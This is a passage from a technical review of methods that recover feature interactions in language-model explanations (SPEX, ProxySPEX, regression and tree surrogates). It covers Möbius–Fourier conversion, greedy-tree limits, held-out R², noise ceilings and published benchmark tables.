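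### The failure of sparse Möbius recovery in practice

*Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas and colleagues, 2024) proposed an algorithm that recovers sparse Möbius coefficients with bins and peeling, much as SPEX later did for Fourier coefficients. Kang and colleagues prove that both this algorithm and a noise-tolerant version need on the order of K·t·log n queries to recover K interactions of at most t features, and that the chance of failure shrinks as K grows. They call the second version the first noise-tolerant algorithm for the Möbius transform whose number of queries grows more slowly than n. In a simulation with 500 features and 500 interactions, they measured how well it reconstructs the function at different noise levels.

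The proof adds noise to the bins after the transform, rather than to the model's outputs. It assumes that the noise is Gaussian, independent across bins and has the same variance in each, and that the non-zero coefficients all have the same magnitude and are placed at random. The noise stands in for the many small coefficients that are not exactly zero.

Noise in the outputs would affect the bins unequally, because each bin in this algorithm is a Möbius coefficient of the subsampled function and combines between 1 and 2^b outputs. With b = 8, output noise of size s gives bin errors from s to 16s, with a typical size of about 5s. In SPEX, which uses Fourier bins, every bin has an error of s/16. Raising b by one makes the average noise variance 1.5 times larger in the Möbius bins but halves it in the Fourier bins. A theorem that assumes a fixed noise level in each bin does not account for this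 growth. The Möbius bins also share outputs, so their errors are not independent.

The SPEX paper, which appeared a year later and includes all five of the 2024 paper's authors, reports that the earlier algorithm fails in practice "due to noise being amplified by the non-orthogonality". Kang and colleagues give this as a reason for switching to the Fourier basis. Their comparison tables leave out the earlier algorithm, so the size of the failure is unclear, but the arithmetic above supports their explanation. The two papers don't strictly contradict each other, because the theorem concerns a kind of noise that real queries don't produce.

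The 2024 paper already contained signs of the problem. Its real examples were small, such as film reviews of 17 to 38 words. Before measuring R², Kang and colleagues refitted the coefficients by regression, which can correct badly estimated values. They also wrote that large models would probably require more robustness to noise from small interactions.

Erginbas and colleagues return to the Möbius basis with algorithms that choose each query based on earlier answers. The algorithms split the coefficients into smaller and smaller bins and discard any bin whose sum is exactly zero. This suits problems with exact answers, such as counting the connections in a network. With noisy outputs, an empty bin would almost never sum to exactly zero, so the algorithm would keep splitting it. An analyst could instead discard bins whose sums fall below a threshold, but isolating a bin can require combining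 several outputs, which would accumulate their noise. In their example with two splits, one bin combines four outputs and would have an error of 2s.

### Converting a Fourier surrogate to Möbius form

Kang and colleagues recommend recovering the Fourier coefficients first and computing AND interactions from the surrogate. The conversion is

Möbius coefficient of S = (−2)^|S| × (sum of F(T) over all sets T that contain S)

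Here |S| is the number of features in S. Recovering the Fourier coefficients first avoids amplifying the noise during the search, but any error in a recovered coefficient F(T) enters the Möbius coefficient of every subset of T, multiplied by up to 2^|T|. An error of 0.01 in the Fourier coefficient of five features becomes an error of 0.32 in their Möbius coefficient and also affects the Möbius coefficients of the other 31 subsets.

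Missing coefficients do more damage. Suppose that a recovery finds every Fourier coefficient of the invented review except the order-3 term of −1. Its R² is 0.87, but all eight Möbius coefficients are wrong:

| Set | True Möbius coefficient | Converted from the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | 1 |
| never | −2 | −4 |
| fails | −2 | −4 |
| impress | 2 | 0 |
| never, fails | 6 | 10 |
| never, impress | −4 | 0 |
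| fails, impress | −4 | 0 |
| all three | 8 | 0 |

The converted list shows no effect of "impress" and makes the double negative look much stronger than it is. An analyst who reads the AND interactions therefore needs a more complete recovery than one who only predicts the outputs.

The conversion reduces noise only because the surrogate sets every unlisted coefficient to zero. If the analyst queried all 2^n masks and kept every Fourier coefficient, the converted Möbius coefficient of order d would have an error of 2^(d/2) × s, the same as with the direct formula. Dropping the small coefficients removes their noise, but it also removes any real effects they represented, and the factor of (−2)^|S| magnifies that loss too.

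## Fitting a regression or a tree model instead

SPEX has to query the model on masks that suit its decoder. An analyst can instead query the model on uniformly random masks and fit the outputs with either a regression on a list of candidate interactions or an ensemble of decision trees. Neither approach uses bins, so neither has collisions or the decoder's limit of five features. However, a regression can find only the interactions on its list, and a tree ensemble can miss an interaction whose smaller parts have no effect.

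### Regression on every low-order term

The regression represents f as a weighted sum of the parities of all sets of up to d features. The fitted weights are estimates of the Fourier coefficients. The number of terms, leaving out the constant, grows quickly with d:

| Highest order d | Terms for 100 features | Terms for 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 5,050 | 500,500 |
| 3 | 166,750 | 167 million |
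| 5 | 79 million | 8.3 trillion |

Ordinary least squares needs more masks than terms, and many more to be accurate. Suppose there are 100 features, the outputs have no noise, and orders 1 and 2 account for 80% of the variance. A regression on all 5,050 terms of those orders would reach an R² on new masks of about 0.76 if fitted to 31,488 masks, 0.60 with 10,000 and −0.26 with 6,000. With 6,000 masks, the regression has almost as many weights as data points, so it overfits to the 20% of the variance that comes from higher orders.

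LASSO penalizes the sum of the absolute weights, which sets most of them to exactly zero. Like SPEX, it relies on sparsity, so it can work with fewer masks than terms if only a few terms matter. Computation still limits the interaction order, because with 100 features and 20,000 masks, the data table for interactions up to order d = 5 has 1.6 trillion entries.

Different parities are uncorrelated under uniformly random masks, so the terms above order d don't bias the fitted weights on average. They act as extra noise, and their energy stays in the residual, the unexplained part of the output. More masks make the fitted weights more precise but don't recover the omitted terms. On the invented review, a fit of all single words and pairs stops at an R² of 0.87, however many masks the analyst adds.

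Omitted terms cause bias if masks aren't sampled uniformly. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* draws the number of kept features uniformly, so masks that keep almost everything or almost nothing are much more common than under uniform mask sampling. An order-3 parity then has a correlation of one third with each of its three members, and a regression on single features would give each member a false weight equal to one fifth of the omitted coefficient.

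The analyst can also include fewer terms in the regression. *PolySHAP* (2026) describes a regression on an "interaction frontier", a chosen set of terms that need not include every interaction of a given order. This leaves fewer coefficients to estimate, but the analyst has to choose the terms before the fit.

### From trees to Fourier coefficients

ProxySPEX makes that choice by fitting decision trees. A decision tree splits the masks by whether one feature is kept, splits each group again by another feature, and predicts the average output in each final group, called a leaf. Gradient boosting fits hundreds or thousands of small trees in sequence, each to the remaining errors of the earlier ones. Butler and colleagues choose the depth (3, 5 or unlimited), the number of trees (500 to 5,000) and the learning rate by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits on part of the data and tests on the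 rest.

Any tree converts exactly into Fourier coefficients. Take a tree that splits the review's masks by "never" and then by "fails". Its four leaves hold the average scores from the example:

| | "fails" removed | "fails" kept |
|---|---|---|
| "never" removed | 1 | −3 |
| "never" kept | −3 | 3 |

The conversion starts at the leaves and works up the tree. At each split, it combines the two branches' coefficients for each set of features. Half their sum becomes the coefficient for that set, and half their difference (removed minus kept) becomes the coefficient for that set with the splitting feature added.

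In the branch without "never", the constant is (1 − 3)/2 = −1 and the coefficient for "fails" is (1 + 3)/2 = 2. In the branch with "never", they are 0 and −3. Combining the branches gives −0.5 for the constant, −0.5 for "never", (2 − 3)/2 = −0.5 for "fails" and (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5 for the pair, which match the true coefficients.

A tree has coefficients only for features that lie together on one path from the root to a leaf, so a tree of depth 3 has no coefficient above order 3. A tree can also create an interaction that the model lacks. Suppose two words have separate, additive effects and a tree splits on the second word in only one branch of the first. The conversion then assigns half of the second word's effect to that word and half to the pair. Later trees have to cancel this false interaction and may not cancel it fully.

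After the conversion, Butler and colleagues keep the largest coefficients. They re-estimate these by regression on the same masks if this lowers the cross-validation error.

### Why greedy splits need a lower-order signal

Standard tree software is greedy, meaning it picks the single split that most reduces the squared error at each step. Under uniform masks, splitting on feature i at the root reduces the error by exactly F({i})². Interactions that contain i contribute nothing, because their effects cancel when the other features vary at random.

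In the review, a first split on "never" or on "fails" removes 0.25 of the variance of 7.75, and a split on "impress" removes nothing. After the split on "never", a split on "fails" removes another 6.5, because the interaction between the two words now appears as an effect of "fails" within each branch. Splitting on "impress" then removes the remaining 1. The tree captures all of the variance, but only because "never" has a small effect of its own, worth 3% of the variance.

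In a pure parity of two features, neither feature has an effect on its own, on average. The output is +1 when both features are kept or both removed, and −1 otherwise. Whether the first feature is kept or removed, the output is +1 half the time and −1 half the time, so its average is 0. Splitting on either feature alone therefore doesn't reduce the error. Splitting on both in turn would remove all of it, but a greedy algorithm evaluates only one split at a time.

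On a finite sample, every feature correlates slightly with the output by chance, so the algorithm splits more or less at random. This sometimes helps, because once a path splits on one feature of the interacting pair, the other becomes an obvious split. A fully grown tree on 5,000 masks has about 12 splits on each path, so with 100 features, a path includes one of the pair by chance about a fifth of the time.

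Larger parities don't benefit in this way. A parity of five produces no detectable signal until the path already contains four of its members, which happens on fewer than one path in 1,000. By then, only a few masks remain in the group.

*Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian, 2024) gives the exact condition, called the merged staircase property. The non-zero coefficients must have an order in which each coefficient's feature set adds at most one feature that no earlier set contains. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ satisfies this because the third term adds only feature 3, even though all three pairs have coefficients of zero. Trees can therefore find an interaction whose direct subsets are all missing, provided that other terms introduce its features.

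If a function violates the condition, the error of a greedy tree or a random forest (an average of many trees) stays above a fixed level unless the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of features, n. If a function satisfies the condition and has no exact cancellations, a single greedy tree needs samples in proportion to 2^s × log n, where s is the number of features that matter. For a film review in which 30 words matter, 2^s is about a billion, so the guarantee is little help in predicting how ProxySPEX performs in practice.

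The condition is also a matter of degree. Tan and colleagues change the example to αx₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and show that the number of samples needed grows at least in proportion to 1/α². By a rough calculation, with 100 features and about 5,300 masks, the largest chance effect among irrelevant features typically appears to explain 0.14% of the remaining variance. A tree can split on a feature whose own effect is above that threshold, and can then find its interactions. By comparison, SPEX needs a coefficient to hold about 1.6% of the remaining energy, with six times as many queries.

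ANDs usually pass this test easily. In an AND of eight features, each feature alone accounts for 0.4% of the variance. A tree can store this AND on a single path, but the conversion spreads it over 256 equal coefficients, so keeping only the 200 largest would discard part of it.

Two changes could help with parities. The first is to look ahead when choosing splits. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) scores each candidate first split by the accuracy of the tree grown beneath it. It proves that this method can reach nearly perfect accuracy on data where a greedy tree barely beats guessing because it uses its splits on weakly correlated decoy features. One step of lookahead is enough for a pure parity of two features, but a pure parity of five would need several.

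The other change is to keep each feature with a probability other than one half. At 60%, each member of a pure pair explains about 4% of the variance by itself, enough for the trees to find. Each member of a parity of five would still explain only a few millionths of the variance. *Decision tree heuristics can fail, even in the smoothed setting* (2021) shows that greedy trees fail badly on some functions even after small random changes to the input distribution break such exact ties. According to the paper, real data may not resemble these functions, and guarantees might hold for monotone functions, in which adding a feature never lowers the output, but the double negative in the review is not monotone.

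### The evidence that language model interactions are hierarchical

Butler and colleagues argue that language models rarely produce isolated high-order interactions. Their main measure is the direct subset rate. For each of the k largest coefficients, they remove one feature at a time from its feature set and find the fraction of the resulting subsets whose coefficients are also among the k largest. The rate is the average of these fractions. In the review, the five non-zero coefficients score 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1/3, which average to 0.87. The last score is 1/3 because only one of the three pairs inside the order-3 set has a non-zero coefficient.

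They measured 20 film reviews of 256 to 512 words and 20 image–caption pairs with 60 to 85 features. The rate was above 80% for every k they plotted. A looser measure, which requires that a set can be built up one feature at a time through other large coefficients, was nearly 100%. This is the most relevant result for trees, since a spectrum that scores 100% on this measure also has the merged staircase property. The strictest measure, which requires every subset to be on the list, was lower and fell as k grew.

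The direct subset rate overstates the evidence for hierarchy, because single features count as fully hierarchical whenever the constant is on the list. If the top 100 coefficients were the constant, 69 single words and 30 pairs, the rate would reach 80% with only 10 of the pairs having both words on the list. Butler and colleagues don't report the rate separately for each order.

The choice of data also favours the hierarchy hypothesis, because the spectra come only from inputs on which SPEX reached an R² above 0.9. Even on those inputs, SPEX is most likely to miss isolated high-order interactions, which would count against the hypothesis.

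These measurements used DistilBERT, a small classifier, for the reviews and CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text, for the captions. Neither model generates text. Butler and colleagues did not measure hierarchy on their question-answering tasks, which used Llama models, yet in April 2026 they described hierarchy as "common in complex machine learning models".

### Two synthetic tests with opposite results

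Butler and colleagues tested the assumption directly on functions they built with known spectra. The "synthetic peak" function assigns coefficients, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, to ten random sets of five features and none to their subsets. Boosted trees did badly on it, as expected from the arithmetic for a parity of five. The "complete hierarchy" function uses ten sets of the same kind but also assigns a random coefficient to every subset. Boosted trees clearly beat LASSO, random forests and a neural network on this function.

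These tests did not include SPEX, but its likely results can be calculated for 256 bins, and they are the reverse of the trees' results. The ten peak coefficients each hold a tenth of the energy on average, which is ample for SPEX's decoder, and order 5 is just within its limit. The complete hierarchy has up to 311 coefficients, and the largest holds at most about 1% of the energy, so SPEX would find few of them. Because the trees and the decoder fail on different spectra, a list that both methods return is better evidence than either list alone.

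### Comparisons with equal numbers of queries

Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX, SPEX and LASSO on four tasks, using random masks for ProxySPEX and LASSO. For n features, they used α × n × log₂ n masks, with α set to 2, 4, 6 and 8. With 100 features, that is about 1,300 to 5,300 masks. They chose the formula by loose analogy with compressed sensing and say that the theory doesn't directly apply.

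On 1,000 new masks per input, ProxySPEX explained more variance than LASSO at small budgets, and its lead grew with the budget while LASSO levelled off. The reported average improvement was roughly 15% to 25%. SPEX was competitive with LASSO only at the larger budgets, because a small budget limits the number of bins. For 100 features and 5,300 masks, the largest design that fits has 32 bins in each group, so a coefficient needs about 12% of the remaining energy to pass the cosine test.

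In a second test at the largest budget, each method chose a few features to remove to change the model's output as much as possible. For ProxySPEX and SPEX, an integer program searched the surrogate for the best combination. ProxySPEX found more influential features than LASSO on all four tasks, but SPEX beat LASSO only on the film reviews. The test is demanding because uniformly random masks almost never remove as few as ten words out of 300, so the surrogate has to predict outputs far from the data it was fitted to.

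These results don't contradict the claim by Kang and colleagues that SPEX is up to 20% more faithful than methods that score features separately, because SPEX had many more queries in that comparison. The tenfold saving of ProxySPEX is in queries, not time. Because fitting the trees also takes time, the total speedup was about threefold for DistilBERT and fivefold for CLIP.

The LASSO in this comparison includes only single features, so the comparison doesn't show that trees beat a regression that also includes pairs and triples of features. *Proxy-Based Approximation* tested such a regression on problems small enough to list all the terms and found it competitive with trees, and sometimes better.

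There is also some doubt about what the question-answering experiments measured. The main text of the ProxySPEX paper gives the output as perplexity and names Llama models with 8 billion parameters. The appendix gives it as log-perplexity for the same HotpotQA task and names a 3-billion-parameter model. The choice of output matters because perplexity can contain interactions that its logarithm lacks.

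The main limitation, which Butler and colleagues acknowledge, is that boosted trees "may not perform as well when interactions have a different structure" from a hierarchy. They cite the synthetic peak test as confirmation.

### Successors in 2026

Two methods from 2026 keep the trees but rely on them less. ProxySHAP, the method in *Proxy-Based Approximation*, extracts Shapley or Banzhaf interactions from the fitted trees. It then corrects the estimate for every candidate set by adding a weighted average of the trees' errors over the queried masks. This relaxes the hierarchy assumption, because a pair that the trees missed entirely can still appear in the final list.

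The correction adds noise. For Shapley interactions of order k among n features, the bound on its variance grows as n^(k−1) divided by the number of masks. With 100 features, the numerator is 100 for pairs, 10,000 for triples and 100 million for sets of five. The correction is recommended below 30 features, or when the number of masks is far above n^(k−1). In the experiments, medium-sized problems needed more than 10,000 masks. On CLIP, with 60 to 72 features, the correction multiplied the computing time by about ten without improving the explanations.

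Using Fourier coefficients would avoid the growth in error with order, since their error is the same for every set. Suppose the trees leave 30% of the variance unexplained on 5,300 new masks. Multiplying the trees' errors by a parity and averaging over the masks estimates that parity's remaining coefficient with a standard error of 0.0075. Even after correcting for testing all 166,750 sets of up to three features, any set with more than about 0.15% of the variance would stand out, with or without a hierarchy. The masks have to be new because the trees have already partly fitted the old ones.

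ProxySHAP had lower error than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets, but the synthetic games among them don't test isolated interactions because they are random sums of ANDs, which are hierarchical in the Fourier basis. In many of the tabular datasets, the explained model is an ensemble of trees, which the paper acknowledges may favour a tree surrogate.

*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a tree surrogate can stay biased even with unlimited queries if the trees can't represent the model. The paper's method, OddSHAP, uses the trees only to choose terms and then estimates the weights by regression. On a dataset with 101 features and about 11,000 masks, its squared error was 0.13, compared with 5.3 for a plain tree surrogate. However, the trees still choose the higher-order terms, so OddSHAP misses isolated interactions, as the trees do.

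OddSHAP also estimates less than a full spectrum. The Shapley value of a feature depends only on Fourier coefficients of odd order, so the method ignores the even ones. In the review, the Shapley values are 1.67 for "never", 1.67 for "fails" and 0.67 for "impress", which add up to the full score of 4. The coefficient for the pair "never, fails" accounts for 81% of the variance but doesn't affect any of these values, because its order is even. A method can therefore estimate all three values perfectly without detecting the double negative.

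## Testing the reconstruction on new masks

The coefficients recovered by SPEX, a regression or a tree ensemble define a surrogate that predicts the model's output for any mask. The main check that researchers report for these methods is held-out R², which measures how well the surrogate's predictions match the model's outputs on masks not used in the recovery. It detects a recovery that has failed badly, but it doesn't show which coefficients are wrong, and a surrogate that scores almost 1 can still mispredict the output for the full, unmasked input.

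### The procedure

1. Draw new masks at random, keeping each feature with probability one half.
2. Query the model on them, with the same placeholder and the same output as in the recovery.
3. Compute the surrogate's prediction for each mask.
4. Add up the squared differences between predictions and outputs, divide by the sum of squared differences between the outputs and their average, and subtract the result from 1.

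A surrogate that predicts every output exactly scores 1, and one that always predicts the average output scores 0. Worse predictions give a negative score, with no lower limit.

Kang and colleagues use 10,000 test masks per input, and Butler and colleagues use 1,000. If R² is near 0.7 and the errors are roughly Gaussian, the standard error of the R² estimate is about 0.005 with 10,000 masks and 0.016 with 1,000. A thousand masks are enough for most purposes and add about 3% to the 31,488 queries of a SPEX run on 100 features.

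The reconstruction has to be tested on masks that were not used to fit it. The previous section's regression on 5,050 single features and pairs, fitted to 6,000 masks, would have an R² of 0.97 on those masks and −0.26 on new ones. An analyst who tries several settings and keeps the one with the best test score has used the test masks for fitting too, and needs another fresh set for the final score.

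Noisy outputs need one more step, because even the exact function f would score below 1 on them. Neuroscientists have the same problem when they predict brain recordings, and they call the best score that a perfect model can expect the noise ceiling. *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression*, which deals with such predictions, explains that an R² can't be interpreted without it, and that repeating the same measurements gives an estimate. For masks, the formula is

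ceiling = V / (V + s²/r)

where V is the variance of f over the test masks, s² is the variance of the noise in one query, and r is the number of queries averaged for each test mask. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) gives the same formula for a correlation, which is the square root of this one, and describes two common estimates. One takes s² from the spread of repeated measurements and subtracts s²/r from the variance of the averaged outputs to get V. The other correlates one half of the repeats with the other half. With two queries per mask, the correlation between the two runs is directly the ceiling for predicting a single query.

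In the earlier case, the outputs had a variance of 1, the noise variance was 0.05 and the surrogate left 0.45 of the variance unexplained. The ceiling on R² is 0.95, so an R² of 0.55 means that the surrogate explains 0.55/0.95 = 58% of the variance that any surrogate could explain. If the noise variance were 0.40 instead, the ceiling would be 0.60, and the same R² would be close to the best possible.

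The ceiling is an expected value, as *Performance of regression models as a function of experiment noise* (2019) points out for a similar formula, so a very good surrogate can score slightly above it.

### What a low score consists of

The difference between the model and the surrogate is itself a sum of parities:

f(m) − f̂(m) = Σₖ (−1)^(m·k) (F(k) − F̂(k))

Here f̂ is the surrogate and F̂(k) its coefficient for the set k, which is zero for every set that the list leaves out. Squaring this and averaging over all masks removes the cross terms, as in Parseval's identity, and leaves the sum of (F(k) − F̂(k))². For an unreported set, the term is F(k)². Dividing by the variance of f gives

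1 − R² = (missing energy + squared coefficient error) / variance of f

The missing energy is the sum of F(k)² over the sets that aren't on the list. The squared coefficient error is the sum of (F̂(k) − F(k))² over the sets that are on the list. It includes the error from spurious coefficients, whose true value is zero, and any error in the constant.

As in the invented review, the score doesn't show which part is at fault. Suppose a model has 100 coefficients with 1% of the variance each. These three lists all have an R² of 0.70:

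| List | Missing energy | Coefficient error |
|---|---|---|
| 70 correct coefficients, 30 missing | 0.30 | 0 |
| All 100 sets, each coefficient off by 55% | 0 | 0.30 |
| 85 correct, 15 missing, 15 spurious of the same size | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Every entry on the first list is correct. The second list has the right interactions but unreliable sizes, and 15 of the 100 interactions on the third don't exist. To tell these cases apart, we need to estimate individual coefficients on new masks, which the next section describes.

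Butler and colleagues write that high faithfulness, their term for R², implies accurate coefficients. This is true of the coefficients taken together, but it holds for a single coefficient only if that coefficient is large. A spurious coefficient adds its own square to the error, so its share of the variance can't exceed 1 − R², and neither can the share of any missing one. With an R² of 0.93, a listed coefficient with more than 7% of the variance can't be spurious. With an R² of 0.55, that threshold is 45%, and one missing interaction could account for nearly half of the variance in the model's output under masking.

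### SPEX on three tasks

The largest published test of this kind is in the SPEX paper. Kang and colleagues ran SPEX with b = 8 on film reviews and the DROP question-answering task, using words as features, and on the HotpotQA question-answering task, using sentences. They compared it with several methods fitted to the same number of masks. LIME fits a sparse linear formula, giving more weight to masks close to the full input. The Banzhaf column shows results from a linear regression on single features with uniform masks, and Faith-Banzhaf extends this regression to all sets of up to two, three or four features. A dash means that the method needed too much compute to run.

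| Task and features | Coefficients from SPEX | SPEX | LIME | Banzhaf | Faith-Banzhaf, order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 | 369.9 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 16–31 | 208.7 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.98 | – |
| 32–63 | 149.7 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.90 | – | – |
| 64–127 | 118.4 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.66 | – | – | – |
| 128–255 | 113.5 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.63 | – | – | – |
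| 256–511 | 100.4 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.62 | – | – | – |
| 512–1,013 | 86.1 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.61 | – | – | – |
| 1,024–2,047 | 81.7 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.59 | – | – | – |
| DROP, 32–63 | 77.1 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.53 | – | – |
| 64–127 | 56.3 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.30 | – | – | – |
| 128–255 | 58.7 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.43 | – | – | – |
| 256–511 | 56.7 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.44 | – | – | – |
| 512–1,023 | 36.3 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.48 | – | – | – |
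| HotpotQA, 8–15 | 108.3 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| 16–31 | 96.4 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.72 | – |
| 32–63 | 79.4 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.59 | – | – |
| 64–127 | 73.0 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.53 | – | – | – |

The outputs here are logits and log-probabilities, not sampled answers, so the noise ceiling should be close to 1 and noise can explain little of the missing variance.

On the reviews, R² falls steadily with length, from 1.00 to 0.71, and the number of recovered coefficients falls from 370 to 82. This fits a spectrum whose energy spreads over more and smaller coefficients while the number of bins stays at 256. Sparser spectra in longer reviews would account for the drop in coefficients but not the drop in R². On DROP, SPEX never explains more than 67% of the variance, and on passages of 256 to 511 words it is only 0.04 ahead of a regression on single words.

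On the longest reviews, SPEX's 82 terms explain more than a linear formula with over a thousand weights, so SPEX still captures something that the linear methods can't. Where Faith-Banzhaf could run, the two methods score similarly, and Faith-Banzhaf at its best order matches or slightly beats SPEX in four of the seven size groups. The scores therefore don't show that SPEX is more accurate than Faith-Banzhaf, and the reason to prefer it on longer inputs is that Faith-Banzhaf needs too much computation.

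### Counting recovered coefficients

Kang and colleagues also report a sparsity ratio, the number of recovered coefficients divided by 2^n, which averages 0.37 for reviews of 8 to 15 words. A surrogate with 37% of all possible coefficients isn't sparse, but its variance is probably still concentrated in a few of them, because a regression on at most 15 single words already explains 84% of the variance. With so few words, the queries cover most of the possible masks, and SPEX can keep subtracting large coefficients until very small ones stand out.

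For reviews of 256 to 511 words, the ratio is about 5 × 10^−78, and the paper reports that only about 10^−100 percent of the coefficients in the SPEX surrogates are non-zero. These numbers describe the surrogates, and they are tiny almost entirely because of the division by 2^n. A linear regression on 500 words has 500 coefficients out of 2^500, which gives a ratio of about 10^−148 whatever the model's outputs are. SPEX would also get a tiny ratio on a random function, whose spectrum is completely dense, because its decoder could recover hardly any coefficients.

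R² is a better guide to how much the list leaves out. If 82 coefficients explain 71% of the variance, those 82 sets hold at least 71% of the energy, which is evidence that the spectrum is concentrated. The other 29% could be in about 60 coefficients just below SPEX's detection limit, in billions of tiny ones, or in a few large ones of order 6 and above.

### Why SHAP scores below zero

The same comparison includes three methods based on Shapley values. SHAP scores single features, while Faith-Shap and Shapley–Taylor also score interactions:

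| Task and features | SHAP | Shapley–Taylor, order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Faith-Shap, order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 16–31 | 0.20 | 0.46 | −710.85 | – | 0.89 | 0.95 | – |
| 32–63 | −0.25 | −0.30 | – | – | 0.82 | – | – |
| 64–127 | −1.17 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 128–255 | −3.94 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
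| 256–511 | −6.77 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 512–1,013 | −4.78 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 1,024–2,047 | −17.31 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| DROP, 32–63 | −0.07 | – | – | – | 0.17 | – | – |
| 64–127 | 0.02 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 128–255 | 0.14 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 256–511 | −5.29 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 512–1,023 | −0.23 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 | −1.09 | – | – | – | −19.14 | −2.33 | 0.73 |
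| 16–31 | 0.23 | – | – | – | −2.28 | 0.40 | – |
| 32–63 | 0.13 | – | – | – | 0.32 | – | – |
| 64–127 | −0.31 | – | – | – | – | – | – |

An R² of −17.31 means that the squared error is about 18 times the variance. Shapley values are meant to divide the difference between the full input's output and the empty input's output among the features, not to predict masked outputs. The usual fitting method gives most weight to masks that remove very few features or nearly all of them.

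For the invented review, an additive formula built from the Shapley values (1.67 each for "never" and "fails", 0.67 for "impress") predicts the classifier's output exactly for the empty and full sentences. For "fails, impress" it predicts 2.33, while the classifier gives −4. Over all eight masks the mean squared error is 13.8 against a variance of 7.75, so R² is −0.78. Interactions that the formula leaves out account for 7.25 of the error. Another 6.25 comes from the constant, because an additive formula that matches the empty and full sentences has an average of 2, halfway between their outputs, while the true average is −0.5.

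SHAP does not aim to predict the output on random masks, so a negative score is little evidence of how well it does what it was designed to do, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge. Comparisons with Banzhaf and Faith-Banzhaf, which do have that aim, are more informative about SPEX.

### Averages over inputs

Each number in these tables is an average over a group of inputs, 20 per group for the reviews. An average R² of 0.71 could come from 20 reviews that all score about 0.71, or from 14 that score 0.95 and six that score 0.15. In the second case, an analyst would get a good explanation for most reviews and a nearly worthless one for the rest, and could tell which they had only by checking the R² of the particular review.

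Averages of R² are also fragile because the score has no lower limit. The Shapley–Taylor average of −710.85 can't describe a typical review. If 19 of the 20 reviews scored 0.9, a score of about −14,000 on the last one would produce that average. A median, or the share of inputs above some threshold, would be more useful than the mean.

The choice of data also matters. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026), a comparison of interpretability methods, notes that researchers have tested SPEX on only a handful of datasets. Scores on three tasks range from 0.48 to 1.00, so they give little basis for guessing the score on a fourth.

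### An interaction that random masks never touch

Random masks mostly test the surrogate on inputs with about half the features removed, far from the unmasked input the analyst wants to explain. If each of 100 features is kept with probability 1/2, 96% of masks keep between 40 and 60 features, and the chance that a mask keeps 90 or more is about 10^−17.

Suppose that the output is a sum of ordinary effects with a variance of 1, plus a bonus of 10 when 15 particular features are all present. A random mask keeps all 15 once in 32,768 draws on average, so a test set of 10,000 masks has a 74% chance of never including the bonus. On those test sets, a surrogate that gets every ordinary effect right but omits the bonus has an R² of 1.00. If one test mask includes the bonus, R² drops only to 0.99. On the full input, the surrogate is wrong by 10, which is ten times the standard deviation of the ordinary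 effects.

A larger random test set would help very little. The bonus contributes only 0.3% of the variance over uniform masks, so R² would be 0.997 even on a test of every possible mask. Testing every mask is practical for inputs of up to 13 features, which have at most 8,192 masks. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* relies on a theorem that a logical model built from AND and OR interactions matches the output on all 2^n masked inputs. Matching every output is a stronger condition than a high R², so an analyst who has all the outputs should also check the largest single error.

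For longer inputs, the remedy is to test the full input and lightly masked versions of it too. With 100 features, the 15-feature bonus is much easier to see there:

| Features removed, out of 100 | Share of masks on which the bonus is active |
|---|---|
| 1 | 85% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 20 | 2.6% |
| Each with probability ½ | 0.003% |

The full input takes one query, and removing each of its 100 features in turn takes another 100. The rest of the test uses a few hundred masks that each remove five or ten features at random. The analyst should compare predicted and actual outputs in their original units. R² is hard to interpret on these masks because the output may barely vary, in which case even a tiny error gives a low score.

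Kang and colleagues ran a removal test in which each method chose the features to remove, as Butler and colleagues did for ProxySPEX. SPEX did about as well as second-order methods on reviews of 32 to 63 words, and better than all the other methods on DROP and HotpotQA at the same length. This shows that the chosen features matter, but not that the surrogate predicted the size of the change. The same queries could be used to compare the predicted change with the actual one.

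A removal score also needs a baseline, because removing almost anything damages a prompt. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) compared each explanation with random sets of the same number of words. On 120 configurations of step-by-step reasoning tasks, they also applied the removal measure from ERASER, an older benchmark that has no such baseline. The two methods gave different results in 44% of cases, and in 92% of those the explanation passed the ERASER measure but did no better than random words under ICE.

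Agreement with human labels is even weaker evidence. HotpotQA marks the sentences a person needs to answer each question. Kang and colleagues found that SPEX's top ten interactions recovered more of these sentences than third-order versions of Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap did. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest third-order interaction consisted of exactly the three labelled sentences. These results make it unlikely that the search is returning noise. But a model can reach its answer from other sentences, and Basu and Chakraborty found no detectable correlation between overlap with human-marked words and their own measure of faithfulness in three models.

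### Interactions that disappear when most features stay

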